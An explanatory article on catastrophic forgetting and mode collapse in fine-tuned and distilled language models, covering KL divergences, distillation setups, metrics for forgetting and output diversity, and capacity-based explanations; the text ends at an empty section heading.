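# Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in fine-tuned and distilled language models

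## Fine-tuning, distillation and the two failures

Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse are two kinds of damage that further training can do to a language model. In catastrophic forgetting, the model loses abilities it had before. For example, it might get worse at writing code after training on medical questions. In mode collapse, the model's output loses variety, so that a hundred requests for a short story produce roughly the same story. Both occur in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a finished model to a narrower job, and in distillation, when they train a small model to imitate a large one. Distilled models are reputed to be the worst affected, but researchers disagree about why, and few have directly tested whether this is true.

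### Training a language model

Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse are both changes in the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The model takes the text so far (the prefix) and gives a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. It first computes a score z_i for each token i, and the softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(z_i/γ) by the sum of exp(z_j/γ) over the whole vocabulary. A high temperature γ flattens the probabilities, while a low one puts nearly all the probability on the top token. To produce an answer, software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again.

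Most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, which adjusts its parameters (weights) to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example answers, and the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities the model gives to the tokens in those answers. Each update raises the probability of those tokens. The loss doesn't depend on how the model handles any other text. If the examples are medical answers, an update that improves them but damages the model's coding ability lowers the loss just as much as one that makes the same improvement and leaves coding intact.

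Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model samples its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, the reward can be based simply on whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. The objective is the average reward over the model's own answers, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

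SFT is off-policy because it trains on text from another source, while RL is on-policy because it trains on the current model's own text. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that text from an earlier version of the model was on-policy when it was collected but matches the current model less well as training proceeds.

### Distillation

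Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, to make it cheaper to run. The simplest version is SFT on answers the teacher wrote. It needs only the teacher's text, so it works even if outsiders can reach the teacher only through a paid interface. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can instead train the student to match all of them at every position, which gives it more information. If the teacher gives "sofa" 0.6 and "couch" 0.35, the student can learn that either word would do, whereas a single sampled answer contains only one of them.

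Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, write the objective in a form that exposes two independent choices:

loss = average, over prompts x and completions y drawn from p, of Σ_t ℓ( student(· | x, y_<t), teacher(· | x, y_<t) )

Here p determines whose text the two models are compared on, and ℓ is the divergence, which measures how far apart their next-token probabilities are. Any p can be combined with any ℓ if the divergence is measured token by token. In practice the two choices have often been made together, because many derivations start from the divergence between whole answers, where reverse KL (defined below) requires student text and forward KL requires teacher text. If a student trained on its own text with reverse KL becomes repetitive, either the choice of text or the divergence could be responsible.

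Song and Zheng use an example to show why it matters whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. A student makes a mistake in an intermediate step of a mathematics problem. The teacher's own solution never contains that mistake, so training on it doesn't show the student how to continue from there. On-policy distillation lets the student make the mistake and then uses the teacher's probabilities at that point. Song and Zheng also cite a 2011 result on imitation learning about how such mistakes accumulate. If a learner has a small error rate ε on the expert's own path, its total loss over T steps can grow as εT² in the worst case, so doubling the length of an answer could quadruple the loss.

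In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) tested on-policy distillation on students of 77 million to 800 million parameters, with a teacher of about 3 billion. Averaged over student sizes, the gains over the starting student were 2.1 times those of the standard methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic reasoning. These scores measure performance on the task being taught, not forgetting or mode collapse. A good teacher can still give misleading guidance after a prefix that no good writer would have produced.

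Zucchet and Linderman treat SFT as off-policy distillation with forward KL, where the teacher is whatever process produced the examples. The developer can't use reverse KL because it requires the teacher's probabilities, and the developer has only samples.

### Entropy and the two KL divergences

Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. For probabilities p(j) it equals −Σ p(j) ln p(j), measured in nats. A model that assigns all probability to one token has entropy 0, and one that assigns equal probability to three tokens has entropy ln 3, about 1.10. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among, which is easier to picture.

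The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two lists, and it comes out differently depending on which list goes first:

Forward KL = KL(teacher || student) = Σ teacher(j) · ln( teacher(j) / student(j) )

Reverse KL = KL(student || teacher) = Σ student(j) · ln( student(j) / teacher(j) )

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability. It is large when the student assigns little probability to a token the teacher often produces, and infinite when the student assigns it none. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalizes the student for producing tokens the teacher hardly ever would, and penalizes it very little for dropping a token altogether.

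A teacher model might assign a probability of 0.49 to each of two good continuations and 0.02 to a poor one. Student A spreads its probability evenly across all three, while student B concentrates its probability on one of the good continuations.

| | Good token | Poor token | Other good token | Entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
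| Student A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

A is a much closer match than B under forward KL, because the good token that B dropped adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02) = 1.57 to B's divergence, while the token B favours subtracts only 0.33. B is the closer match under reverse KL, because A produces the poor token a third of the time, which adds 0.94 to A's divergence. Textbooks therefore call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in the probabilities.

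Reverse KL favors B only narrowly, though. If the teacher gives the poor token 0.04 instead of 0.02, and each good one 0.48, reverse KL becomes 0.46 for A and 0.59 for B, so the spread-out student, A, scores better under both measures. Reverse KL therefore tends to make students drop answers, but does not always do so, and experiments are needed to measure how far it lowers entropy in real students.

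The example's result also depends on offering only two students. A student that could copy the teacher exactly would score zero on both divergences. Zucchet and Linderman show that when a student is already close to its teacher, the two divergences push the weights in the same direction to a first approximation. The choice between them matters only when the student cannot match the teacher or starts far from it. A small student with a large teacher could easily be in either position, so size can matter even if the objective causes the damage.

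### Catastrophic forgetting

The name "catastrophic forgetting" goes back to a 1989 experiment on arithmetic. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training. It was 1% after five more rounds and zero by the fifteenth. Accuracy fell during the new training even on 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets.

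In a 1959 study, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of this task. After an amount of new training that left people still able to recall about half of the old pairs, the network produced almost none of them correctly.

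French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the network's use of a single set of weights to store everything. Sharing weights makes the network useful because it lets it generalise, but it also means that changing a weight for the new task changes it for the old ones.

McCloskey and Cohen's network learned all the pairs when they trained it on both lists at once, so the original demonstration of catastrophic forgetting was not a case of a network running out of space. When Roger Ratcliff ran similar tests in 1990, adding units to the hidden layer did not reduce the interference. These were toy networks, though, and the results may not hold for modern language models.

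Fine-tuning makes language models forget, though their performance on earlier tasks seldom falls to zero, and the term "catastrophic forgetting" is now used for partial losses as well. French also reports a more hopeful finding from earlier networks. Those pretrained on random samples from a highly regular domain stopped showing catastrophic interference in later learning, presumably because new examples then looked much like old ones. The same reasoning suggests that language models should be fairly safe from forgetting, since they are pretrained on a vast sample of human text.

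### Mode collapse is not model collapse

Student B in the table is an example of mode collapse, because it was trained on two good answers and produces only one. The term came to language models from image generation, where researchers used it for networks that could draw only a few of the kinds of picture in their training data. Low variety is a fault only when the question allows more and the model, or its teacher, used to produce more. A model that answers "56" every time someone asks for seven times eight is working correctly. Mode collapse can happen without a loss of accuracy, since the answer B produces is a good one.

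"Model collapse" is different from mode collapse, despite the similar name. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a decay over generations of models, each trained on text generated by its predecessor. Rare outcomes tend to disappear first. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each generation learns from 1,000 samples. The chance that the outcome is missing from the first 1,000 samples is about 37%, and once it is missing, later generations that learn only from the samples cannot recover it. If the process continues for long enough, only one outcome remains.

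Keeping a fairly small amount of real data in the training set limits model collapse, at least in the settings people have tried. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model over successive generations and found only minor degradation when they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that repeated training on a mix of real and synthetic data avoids collapse as long as the synthetic share stays below a bound that depends on the task.

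Some of the confusion comes from researchers defining "model collapse" in different ways. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse by hand and found eight definitions. One, the disappearance or blurring of modes in the real data, is sometimes called "mode collapse". Another, the shrinking of variance towards zero, is hard to distinguish from mode collapse in practice. *Context Collapse* (2026) revisits the same eight definitions.

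Model collapse requires a loop in which several generations of models train on earlier models' output, while mode collapse can occur in one model after one round of training, even when people wrote every example. Distillation from a fixed teacher is a single step, so it lacks this loop. On-policy training resembles the loop more closely because the model trains on its own text, but a teacher or a reward still supplies the target from outside. Catastrophic forgetting is also distinct from model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues call it a close concept in a fundamentally different setting, since their loop has no new task to displace an old one.

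### The claim about small students

In *Being Strong Progressively!*, Liu and Zhang (2025) give the common view that distilled students often struggle to keep the abilities they had because of their "smaller parameter capacity", especially when the teacher is much larger. The result, they write, is overwritten parameters, worse performance on earlier tasks, or repetitive and biased output. They add that reverse KL may make both failures worse, while forward KL protects existing knowledge but produces a weaker student. They make these claims to motivate their own training method, which orders examples from easy to hard, and the claims don't establish whether their experiments measured either failure.

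That passage contains two explanations, one about size and one about the objective. If student models forget because they are too small, a developer can use a larger student or teach it less. If the objective makes them repetitive, a developer can change the objective and keep the student small. Other researchers attribute forgetting to the absence of old data from the new training, to changes in particular weights that old tasks depended on, or to off-policy text that shifts the model's outputs away from its earlier ones. Some doubt that the old abilities are lost at all. The main alternative explanation for mode collapse is that the training data had little variety to begin with.

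The "capacity gap" is less about parameters than its name suggests. Song and Zheng describe scaling experiments in which the student's size and number of training tokens stay fixed while the teacher improves. Better teachers help at first, but past some point they make the student worse. Training the student for longer changes which teacher is best for it, so some of what looks like limited capacity may be insufficient training. These experiments measured how well students predict held-out text, which doesn't directly show whether they retain old abilities or produce varied outputs.

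The dispute has lasted partly because distillation papers seldom check what the student has lost. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that they typically report how much of the teacher's headline score the student kept, and leave calibration, robustness and diversity to specialists. A student can match its teacher's headline score but differ from it in almost any other respect. Wang cites a study of distilled code models in which tests found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores.

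## How forgetting and loss of variety are measured

Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model on old tasks before and after the new training. They measure loss of variety by sampling many answers to the same prompt.

### Gain on the new task and drop on old tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, summarise a training run with two numbers. If A(model, task) is a model's accuracy on a task, then:

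gain = A(after, new task) − A(before, new task)

drop = average, over old tasks j, of [ A(before, j) − A(after, j) ]

Suppose a model improves from 40% to 55% on the new task, but falls from 70% to 66% on one old task and from 50% to 48% on another. Its gain on the new task is 15 points, and its average drop on the old tasks is 3 points.

The drop in performance on old tasks isn't enough to rank training methods, because a model that learns nothing forgets nothing. Chen and colleagues ran SFT with two learning rates, which set the size of each update. At a tenth of their usual rate, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Comparing two methods at one setting each may therefore only show which method changed the model more.

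One way to compare forgetting across runs is to train every model to the same loss on the new text and then measure the damage to its old abilities. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forgetting in Language Models*, and counted a run as a failure if it hadn't reached the target loss after 100 passes through the data.

Another solution is to run each method at many settings, plot the gain on the new task against the drop on old ones, and keep the runs that no other run of the same method beats on both. These runs form a curve of the method's best trade-offs. If one method's curve has a smaller drop at every level of gain, that method is better. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much the developer needs the new task. Trying more settings can only improve a curve, so a fair comparison requires a similar number of runs for each method.

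The drop also depends on which old tasks the researchers test. Common choices are:

- **Knowledge:** multiple-choice exam questions, usually from a benchmark called MMLU.
- **Reasoning and common sense:** mathematics problems, logic puzzles and questions about everyday situations.
- **Instruction following:** prompts with rules that software can check, such as a word limit.
- **Safety:** harmful requests that the model should refuse.

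Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. But harmful requests alone are a poor test, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Wang argues that tests of refusal need to cover both refusing too little and refusing too much.

Even a broad set of accuracy tests misses some changes in how a model behaves. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built *CapTrack*, a test suite that also covers a model's default behaviour and how reliably it carries out a task. In models of up to 80 billion parameters, they found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour as well as in knowledge.

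### Loss on pretraining text

Marek and colleagues mostly avoid choosing old tasks. They measure how well the fine-tuned model still predicts the kind of text it learned from in pretraining:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ_t ln p( x_t | x_<t )

Here x_t is the token at position t and N is the number of tokens in the test text. The measure covers everything in the pretraining data, in proportion to how often it appears there.

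A rise in loss of a few hundredths of a nat is hard to interpret, so Marek and colleagues convert it into an amount of pretraining. Suppose fine-tuning slightly raises the loss of a model pretrained on 100 billion tokens. If a model of the same size pretrained on only 90 billion tokens has that same loss, the fine-tuning did as much damage as removing 10% of the pretraining tokens. They call this a compute multiplier of 90%.

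The two models in that comparison have the same average loss but not necessarily the same abilities. A model with 10% less pretraining is probably slightly worse at everything, while a fine-tuned model could be unchanged on most text and much worse on one kind. The conversion also depends on how long the model was pretrained. Loss falls more slowly as pretraining continues, so the same rise in loss corresponds to a larger share of the pretraining tokens when a model has been heavily pretrained.

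Outsiders often can't use this measure, because the developers of most open-weight models don't publish their pretraining data. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, they measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

### Counting lost and gained answers separately

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before training and 62 after. It may have lost 12 answers it used to get right and gained 14 new ones. The usual measure compares the totals, so it would show no forgetting even though the model lost a fifth of its earlier correct answers.

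In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compare models question by question. They measure forgetting as the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and count those that go from wrong to right separately. They argue that pieces of knowledge aren't interchangeable, so learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

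On multiple-choice tests, some of the 12 lost answers may have been lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Guesses are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy a gets about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. They estimate the share of questions that changed by chance as follows, and subtract it:

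chance changes = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

With four options, the example gives 0.40/3 × 0.38, or about 5%. The 12 lost answers become about 7, and the 14 gained become about 9. The formula takes the same amount off both, so the net change is still 2. (The paper's own example is a fall from 80% to 70%, for which it puts corrected forgetting at about 6%. Its formula gives 8%.)

This correction can be too small because it assumes that a lucky guess turns wrong at the model's overall error rate. A model that guessed on a question before training may well guess again afterwards, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, knowing the same 47 answers before and after training and guessing the other 53 each time. It would lose about 10 answers and gain about 10 without any change in knowledge, but the formula would remove only about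 5 of each. Real models don't guess evenly, so the correction's true error is uncertain. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter count, which required consistent results across repeated runs, and found the same overall trends.

They applied the corrected measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after training. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions. The last column shows the loss divided by the model's corrected accuracy before training, which approximates the share of its knowledge the model lost.

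| Model after training | Type of training | Lost | Gained | Loss as share of earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | Instruction following | 10.8 | 11.4 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | Distillation for reasoning | 9.3 | 15.4 | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | Distillation for reasoning | 8.7 | 14.3 | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | Distillation for reasoning | 6.0 | 10.0 | 8% |
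| OpenMath2, 8B | Mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 | 53% |
| Intellect-2, 32B | RL for reasoning | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2% |

The Llama 3.1 row shows the pattern from the 60-to-62 example in a real model. Its corrected accuracy rose only from 54.5% to 55.1%, although more than a fifth of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Intellect-2 is a useful check on the method because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training left it largely unchanged. Its losses of about 1% therefore suggest how much noise remains after the correction, at least for a large model that seldom has to guess.

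The three R1-Distill models are students of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. A student's average accuracy can improve despite a severe loss in one area. The 8B student's corrected accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.1% overall, and from 3.7% to 52.4% on mathematics problems without answer options, but it fell from 79.1% to 36.5% on the questions grouped as "culture". That group contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so it is weak evidence about culture in general.

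Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in most widely used training pipelines, where "moderate" means 10% to 20% of questions. They contrast this with the extensive forgetting reported in much of the earlier literature.

Some apparent forgetting is a failure to answer in the required format. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that stored the correct answer in a variable and printed the variable, so the scoring software missed it. Other models answered with a number when the test required a letter. Using a second language model to read the answers corrected some outliers. Models specialised for coding or mathematics also appeared to forget a lot when the researchers gave them only the questions, but much less when the prompt included examples of the format. Because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, some researchers also probe a model's hidden representations.

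### Unrecovered loss

A comparison of the model before and after training misses anything it learned halfway through and then lost. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, track each prompt's success rate, meaning the chance that a sampled answer is correct, at regular checkpoints during RL. They define:

unrecovered loss = average, over prompts, of [ best success rate so far − present success rate ]

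attained gain = average, over prompts, of [ best success rate so far − starting success rate ]

If the success rate on a prompt rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.5, the attained gain is 0.6 and the unrecovered loss is 0.3. An ordinary before-and-after test would show only the difference between them, a net improvement of 0.3.

Estimates of unrecovered loss tend to be too high when researchers draw few samples, because the best result so far may have been lucky. Suppose the true success rate on a prompt stays at 0.5 and the researchers draw four answers at each of ten checkpoints. The chance that all four answers are correct at one or more checkpoints is 48%, and any lower result after that would look like forgetting. Two runs are comparable only if they have similar numbers of checkpoints and samples.

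### Variety between answers

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) audits the Olmo 3 family of open models. It draws 16 answers to each prompt and measures their variety in four ways.

**Unique word sequences.** This measure counts the distinct sequences of n tokens in a set of answers. Longer answers contain more distinct sequences by chance, so Karouzos and colleagues divide the count by the number expected from random draws:

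score_n = U / ( V · [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T ] )

Here T is the total number of token sequences, U is the number of distinct ones and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The score is an average over sequences of one to five tokens. It counts paraphrases as variety. On story prompts, one Olmo 3 model scored 0.23 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after, even though its stories had become much more alike in meaning. The score also falls when text repeats within a single answer, which is a different fault from giving the same answer many times.

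**Embedding distance.** A separate model converts each answer i into a list of numbers, e_i, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the similarity:

distance = 1 − average, over pairs of answers, of cos( e_i, e_j )

The Olmo 3 stories became more alike on this measure, falling from 0.54 to 0.20. The measure's quality depends on the embedding model. Two essays on the same topic can have similar embeddings even if they reach opposite conclusions, and an embedding model built for ordinary prose may not distinguish two algorithms for the same problem. For code, Karouzos and colleagues also use a specialised embedding model and compare program structure.

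**Contradiction scores.** A classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. Karouzos and colleagues compute:

score = 1 − average, over pairs of answers, of [ P(implies) − P(contradicts) ]

The score is near 0 when the answers all imply each other, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they mostly conflict. It can detect opposing essays that have similar embeddings. But a high score could mean that the model expresses several legitimate points of view or that it is inconsistent about facts, and Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which. They also match sentences by position, so moving a sentence could change the score without changing the meaning.

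**Vendi score.** This measure estimates the effective number of distinct answers. It starts from a table of the cosine similarities between all K answers, divides every entry by K, and finds the eigenvalues λ_i of the result. These add up to 1, so the formula can treat them as probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i ln λ_i )

The table compares the Vendi score with embedding distance for invented sets of 16 answers, where "unrelated" means a cosine similarity of zero.

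| Set of 16 answers | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| 15 identical, 1 unrelated to them | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 8 copies each of two unrelated answers | 0.53 | 2 |
| 16 different answers, every pair 0.53 apart | 0.53 | 7.7 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 16 |

A set of two answers repeated eight times each has the same embedding distance as a set of 16 moderately different answers, but a clearly different Vendi score. The Vendi score also depends on the embedding model, though, and can't exceed the number of samples.

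### Token entropy and repetition loops

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in its answers. It takes little compute because it needs no embedding model and no comparison between answers. But it measures uncertainty about tokens, which may be only weakly related to how many different answers the model gives.

For example, one model might choose at random between two different stories with its first token, then reproduce the chosen story word for word. Over 500 tokens, its average entropy is ln 2 / 500, or 0.0014 nats. Another model might always write the same story but choose at random between two synonyms at 50 places. Its average entropy is 50 times higher, although its outputs differ only in wording.

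In a repetition loop, the model repeats a word, phrase or series of numbers within a single answer and never finishes. Researchers can detect loops by counting repeated word sequences in each answer, or by counting the answers that run to the length limit. The first method can also flag legitimate repetition, such as a song's chorus, and the second can flag long answers that contain no loop.

Measures that compare answers with each other can miss loops. If a model gets stuck repeating a different phrase in each answer, the answers may be far apart in embedding distance, and the model will look varied. Loops do lower accuracy scores, but the drop looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of two related 7B models and found that the merged model often fell into loops without giving a final answer. By their corrected measure, 26% to 34% of all questions went from right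 in one of the original models to wrong in the merged model, depending on the mixing proportions. That figure alone doesn't show whether the merged model had lost the knowledge or just failed to finish its answers.

### Sampling temperature

All measures that compare sampled answers depend on the temperature, which a developer can change without training. If a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at temperature 1, they become 0.80 and 0.20 at temperature 0.6, and 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.3. The same model can therefore give more or less varied answers at different temperatures. A low temperature also makes a model more likely to stay in a repetitive loop, because it is less likely to draw a token that would break the pattern.

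Karouzos and colleagues sample every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the model before fine-tuning is 1.0. Using one temperature removes an obvious source of error, but the comparison may still be unfair because the same setting can suit one model and make another repetitive or incoherent. A better test is to sample each model at a range of temperatures and compare variety at equal quality, much as a fair test of forgetting compares losses in old abilities at equal gains on the new task. If one model is less varied at every level of quality, temperature can't explain the difference.

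### Variety among correct answers

A model that gets a problem wrong in 16 different ways has very high variety. Training that removes those errors will lower every variety score, even though losing them is an improvement.

Karouzos and colleagues separate errors from useful variety on tasks with checkable answers. They calculate embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt and again among only the correct ones, using prompts with at least two correct answers. On a test of instruction following, 83% of the fall in variety remained among correct answers, so most of it was a loss of useful variety. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained.

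This method introduces its own bias. A weak model mostly has two correct answers on the easier prompts, while a strong model also has them on hard ones, so the two averages cover different prompts. Comparing the models only on prompts that both solve at least twice would help. Stories and opinions have no correct answer to select, so researchers have to rely on human or automated judgments of quality.

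### pass@k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a question with probability m and the samples are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − m)^k

A test's score is the average over its questions. Suppose model A solves each of two questions 30% of the time, while model B solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | Success rate, question 1 | Success rate, question 2 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@16 |
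|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.997 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.50 |

B is better with one attempt, but A is slightly ahead with two. With 16 attempts, A almost always solves both questions, while B can solve at most one. The same reversal occurs in real models. On HumanEval, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored higher than the ordinary chat version at pass@1 (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower at pass@16 (95.7% to 98.2%).

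If B is a fine-tuned version of A, its lower pass@16 reflects forgetting, because it can no longer solve the second question. Researchers often treat falling pass@k as a sign of lost variety, and lost variety can accompany it, since a model that always tries the same method will fail wherever that method fails. Identifying which questions a model has stopped solving requires the success rate for each question, not just the average.

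In practice, researchers draw n answers, find that c are correct, and calculate the chance that k of them picked at random would include a correct one:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@k is useful only where guessing rarely works, because on a question with four options, for example, a model that guesses at random has a pass@16 of 0.99.

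### Reporting what a distilled student loses

Wang proposed in April 2026 that each distillation paper include a "Distillation Loss Statement" to fill the gap in what these papers report. The statement would give the student's intended use, the main score, the other abilities that matter for that use, and how the authors tested them. It would also list the losses they found and explain why the remaining ones are acceptable. Wang doesn't expect a student to keep all of its teacher's behaviours, and notes that some aren't worth preserving.

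Wang lists losses that a main score can miss. Several relate to forgetting and mode collapse, such as the loss of rare kinds of answer, of the probabilities given to alternative answers, and of the boundary between requests a model refuses and those it accepts. Wang suggests comparing students trained to reason with many samples from the teacher, and including problems near the limit of what the teacher can solve.

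Wang's proposal compares the student with its teacher, but forgetting is a change in the student. Suppose a teacher scores 90% on legal questions and the student scores 60% both before and after distillation. The student is 30 points behind its teacher but has forgotten nothing. If its score had fallen from 60% to 50%, it would have forgotten something, whatever the teacher's score. Variety raises a similar problem, because a student with uniform output may have accurately copied a teacher whose output was also uniform. To test whether small students are more prone to either failure, a paper would need to report scores for the teacher and for the student before and after distillation.

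## Limited capacity as the cause of forgetting

The simplest explanation for forgetting in small models is that a fixed number of parameters can store only so much information. If pretraining has used nearly all of that capacity, the model can learn something new only by overwriting something old, and no training method can prevent this. The remedies are to use a larger model, choose one with less pretraining, or teach it less.

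### Bits per parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, based on invented facts that the models saw 1,000 times each. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can only be memorised. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

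At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model could store 14 billion bits and a 1B student could store 2 billion. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Compressing a model by storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce its capacity, but using 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the model could store 12 to 24 million bits, or one bit for every 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Compute-efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the same model would have been trained on 120 million tokens and had one bit for every 5 to 10 of them.

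A model doesn't need to store every token, because text is full of regularities. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual examples until their capacity is full, then memorise less as they begin to generalise. A model at capacity may therefore be able to make room by replacing memorised examples with general rules, without losing any ability a user would notice.

Small models are often trained on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-efficient, because developers pay to train a model once but pay to run it every time someone uses it. Marek and colleagues cite ratios of up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. If saturation causes forgetting, these models should be the most vulnerable.

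### English first, then Spanish

Marek and colleagues first trained a small model on English and Spanish together until its loss stopped improving. At every share of Spanish they tried, the model couldn't reach a low loss on both languages at once, so it lacked the capacity to learn both well, regardless of training order. McCloskey and Cohen's network, by contrast, learned both of its lists when it trained on them together.

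They then pretrained models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for forgetting:

total loss = loss on Spanish + λ × change in predictions on English

A higher λ makes forgetting more costly. They tried a range of values in two sets of models:

- **Same size, different amounts of pretraining:** models of 6 million parameters forgot more the longer their pretraining had lasted.
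- **Different sizes, same pretraining loss:** larger models forgot less.

With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced the forgetting, but the small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target.

The penalty helps show whether a model forgets because it lacks capacity or because its training doesn't discourage forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't discourage it, so a model may overwrite its English even when it has plenty of spare capacity. Under a strong penalty, overwriting English raises the total loss by more than the improvement in Spanish lowers it. A model with spare capacity can still improve its Spanish, because some settings of its weights work well for both languages. A model without spare capacity has no such settings, so its Spanish stops improving before it reaches the target.

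A failed run doesn't prove that no good weights exist, since training may not have found them in 100 passes through the data. The experiment with mixed languages makes a real lack of capacity more likely. The comparison at equal pretraining loss also confounds model size with amount of training, because smaller models need more tokens to reach a given loss.

### Competition between tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, show how limited capacity could cause forgetting during training. They analysed a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for N features. Training keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task.

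Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the data and a rare task 8%, and the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Multiplying importance by the task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.08. A network with room for three features uses all of them for the common task, but would use a fourth for the rare task.

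Huang and colleagues pretrained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted examples of an artificial task into the data. Larger models retained more of what they had learned between one batch of examples and the next. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often interfered with the weights used for the artificial task, while in a 1-billion-parameter model the two kinds of update were almost independent.

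Fine-tuning is like an extreme version of this competition, in which the frequency of the old tasks falls to zero. But Huang and colleagues studied pretraining and didn't test heavily trained models.

A network can also have enough capacity but be unable to reuse it. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image classifiers on random labels and then mostly on correct ones. The networks were large enough to learn the correct labels, yet they never did as well as networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. Larger networks recovered almost completely.

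Harwani and Zheng found a similar disadvantage in language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters that trained on code, mathematics or another language before English. This is weaker evidence about capacity because the models that started with English saw more than twice as much English in total. The 1B model also saw only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, so it probably had much unused capacity.

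### Overtrained models and fragile weights

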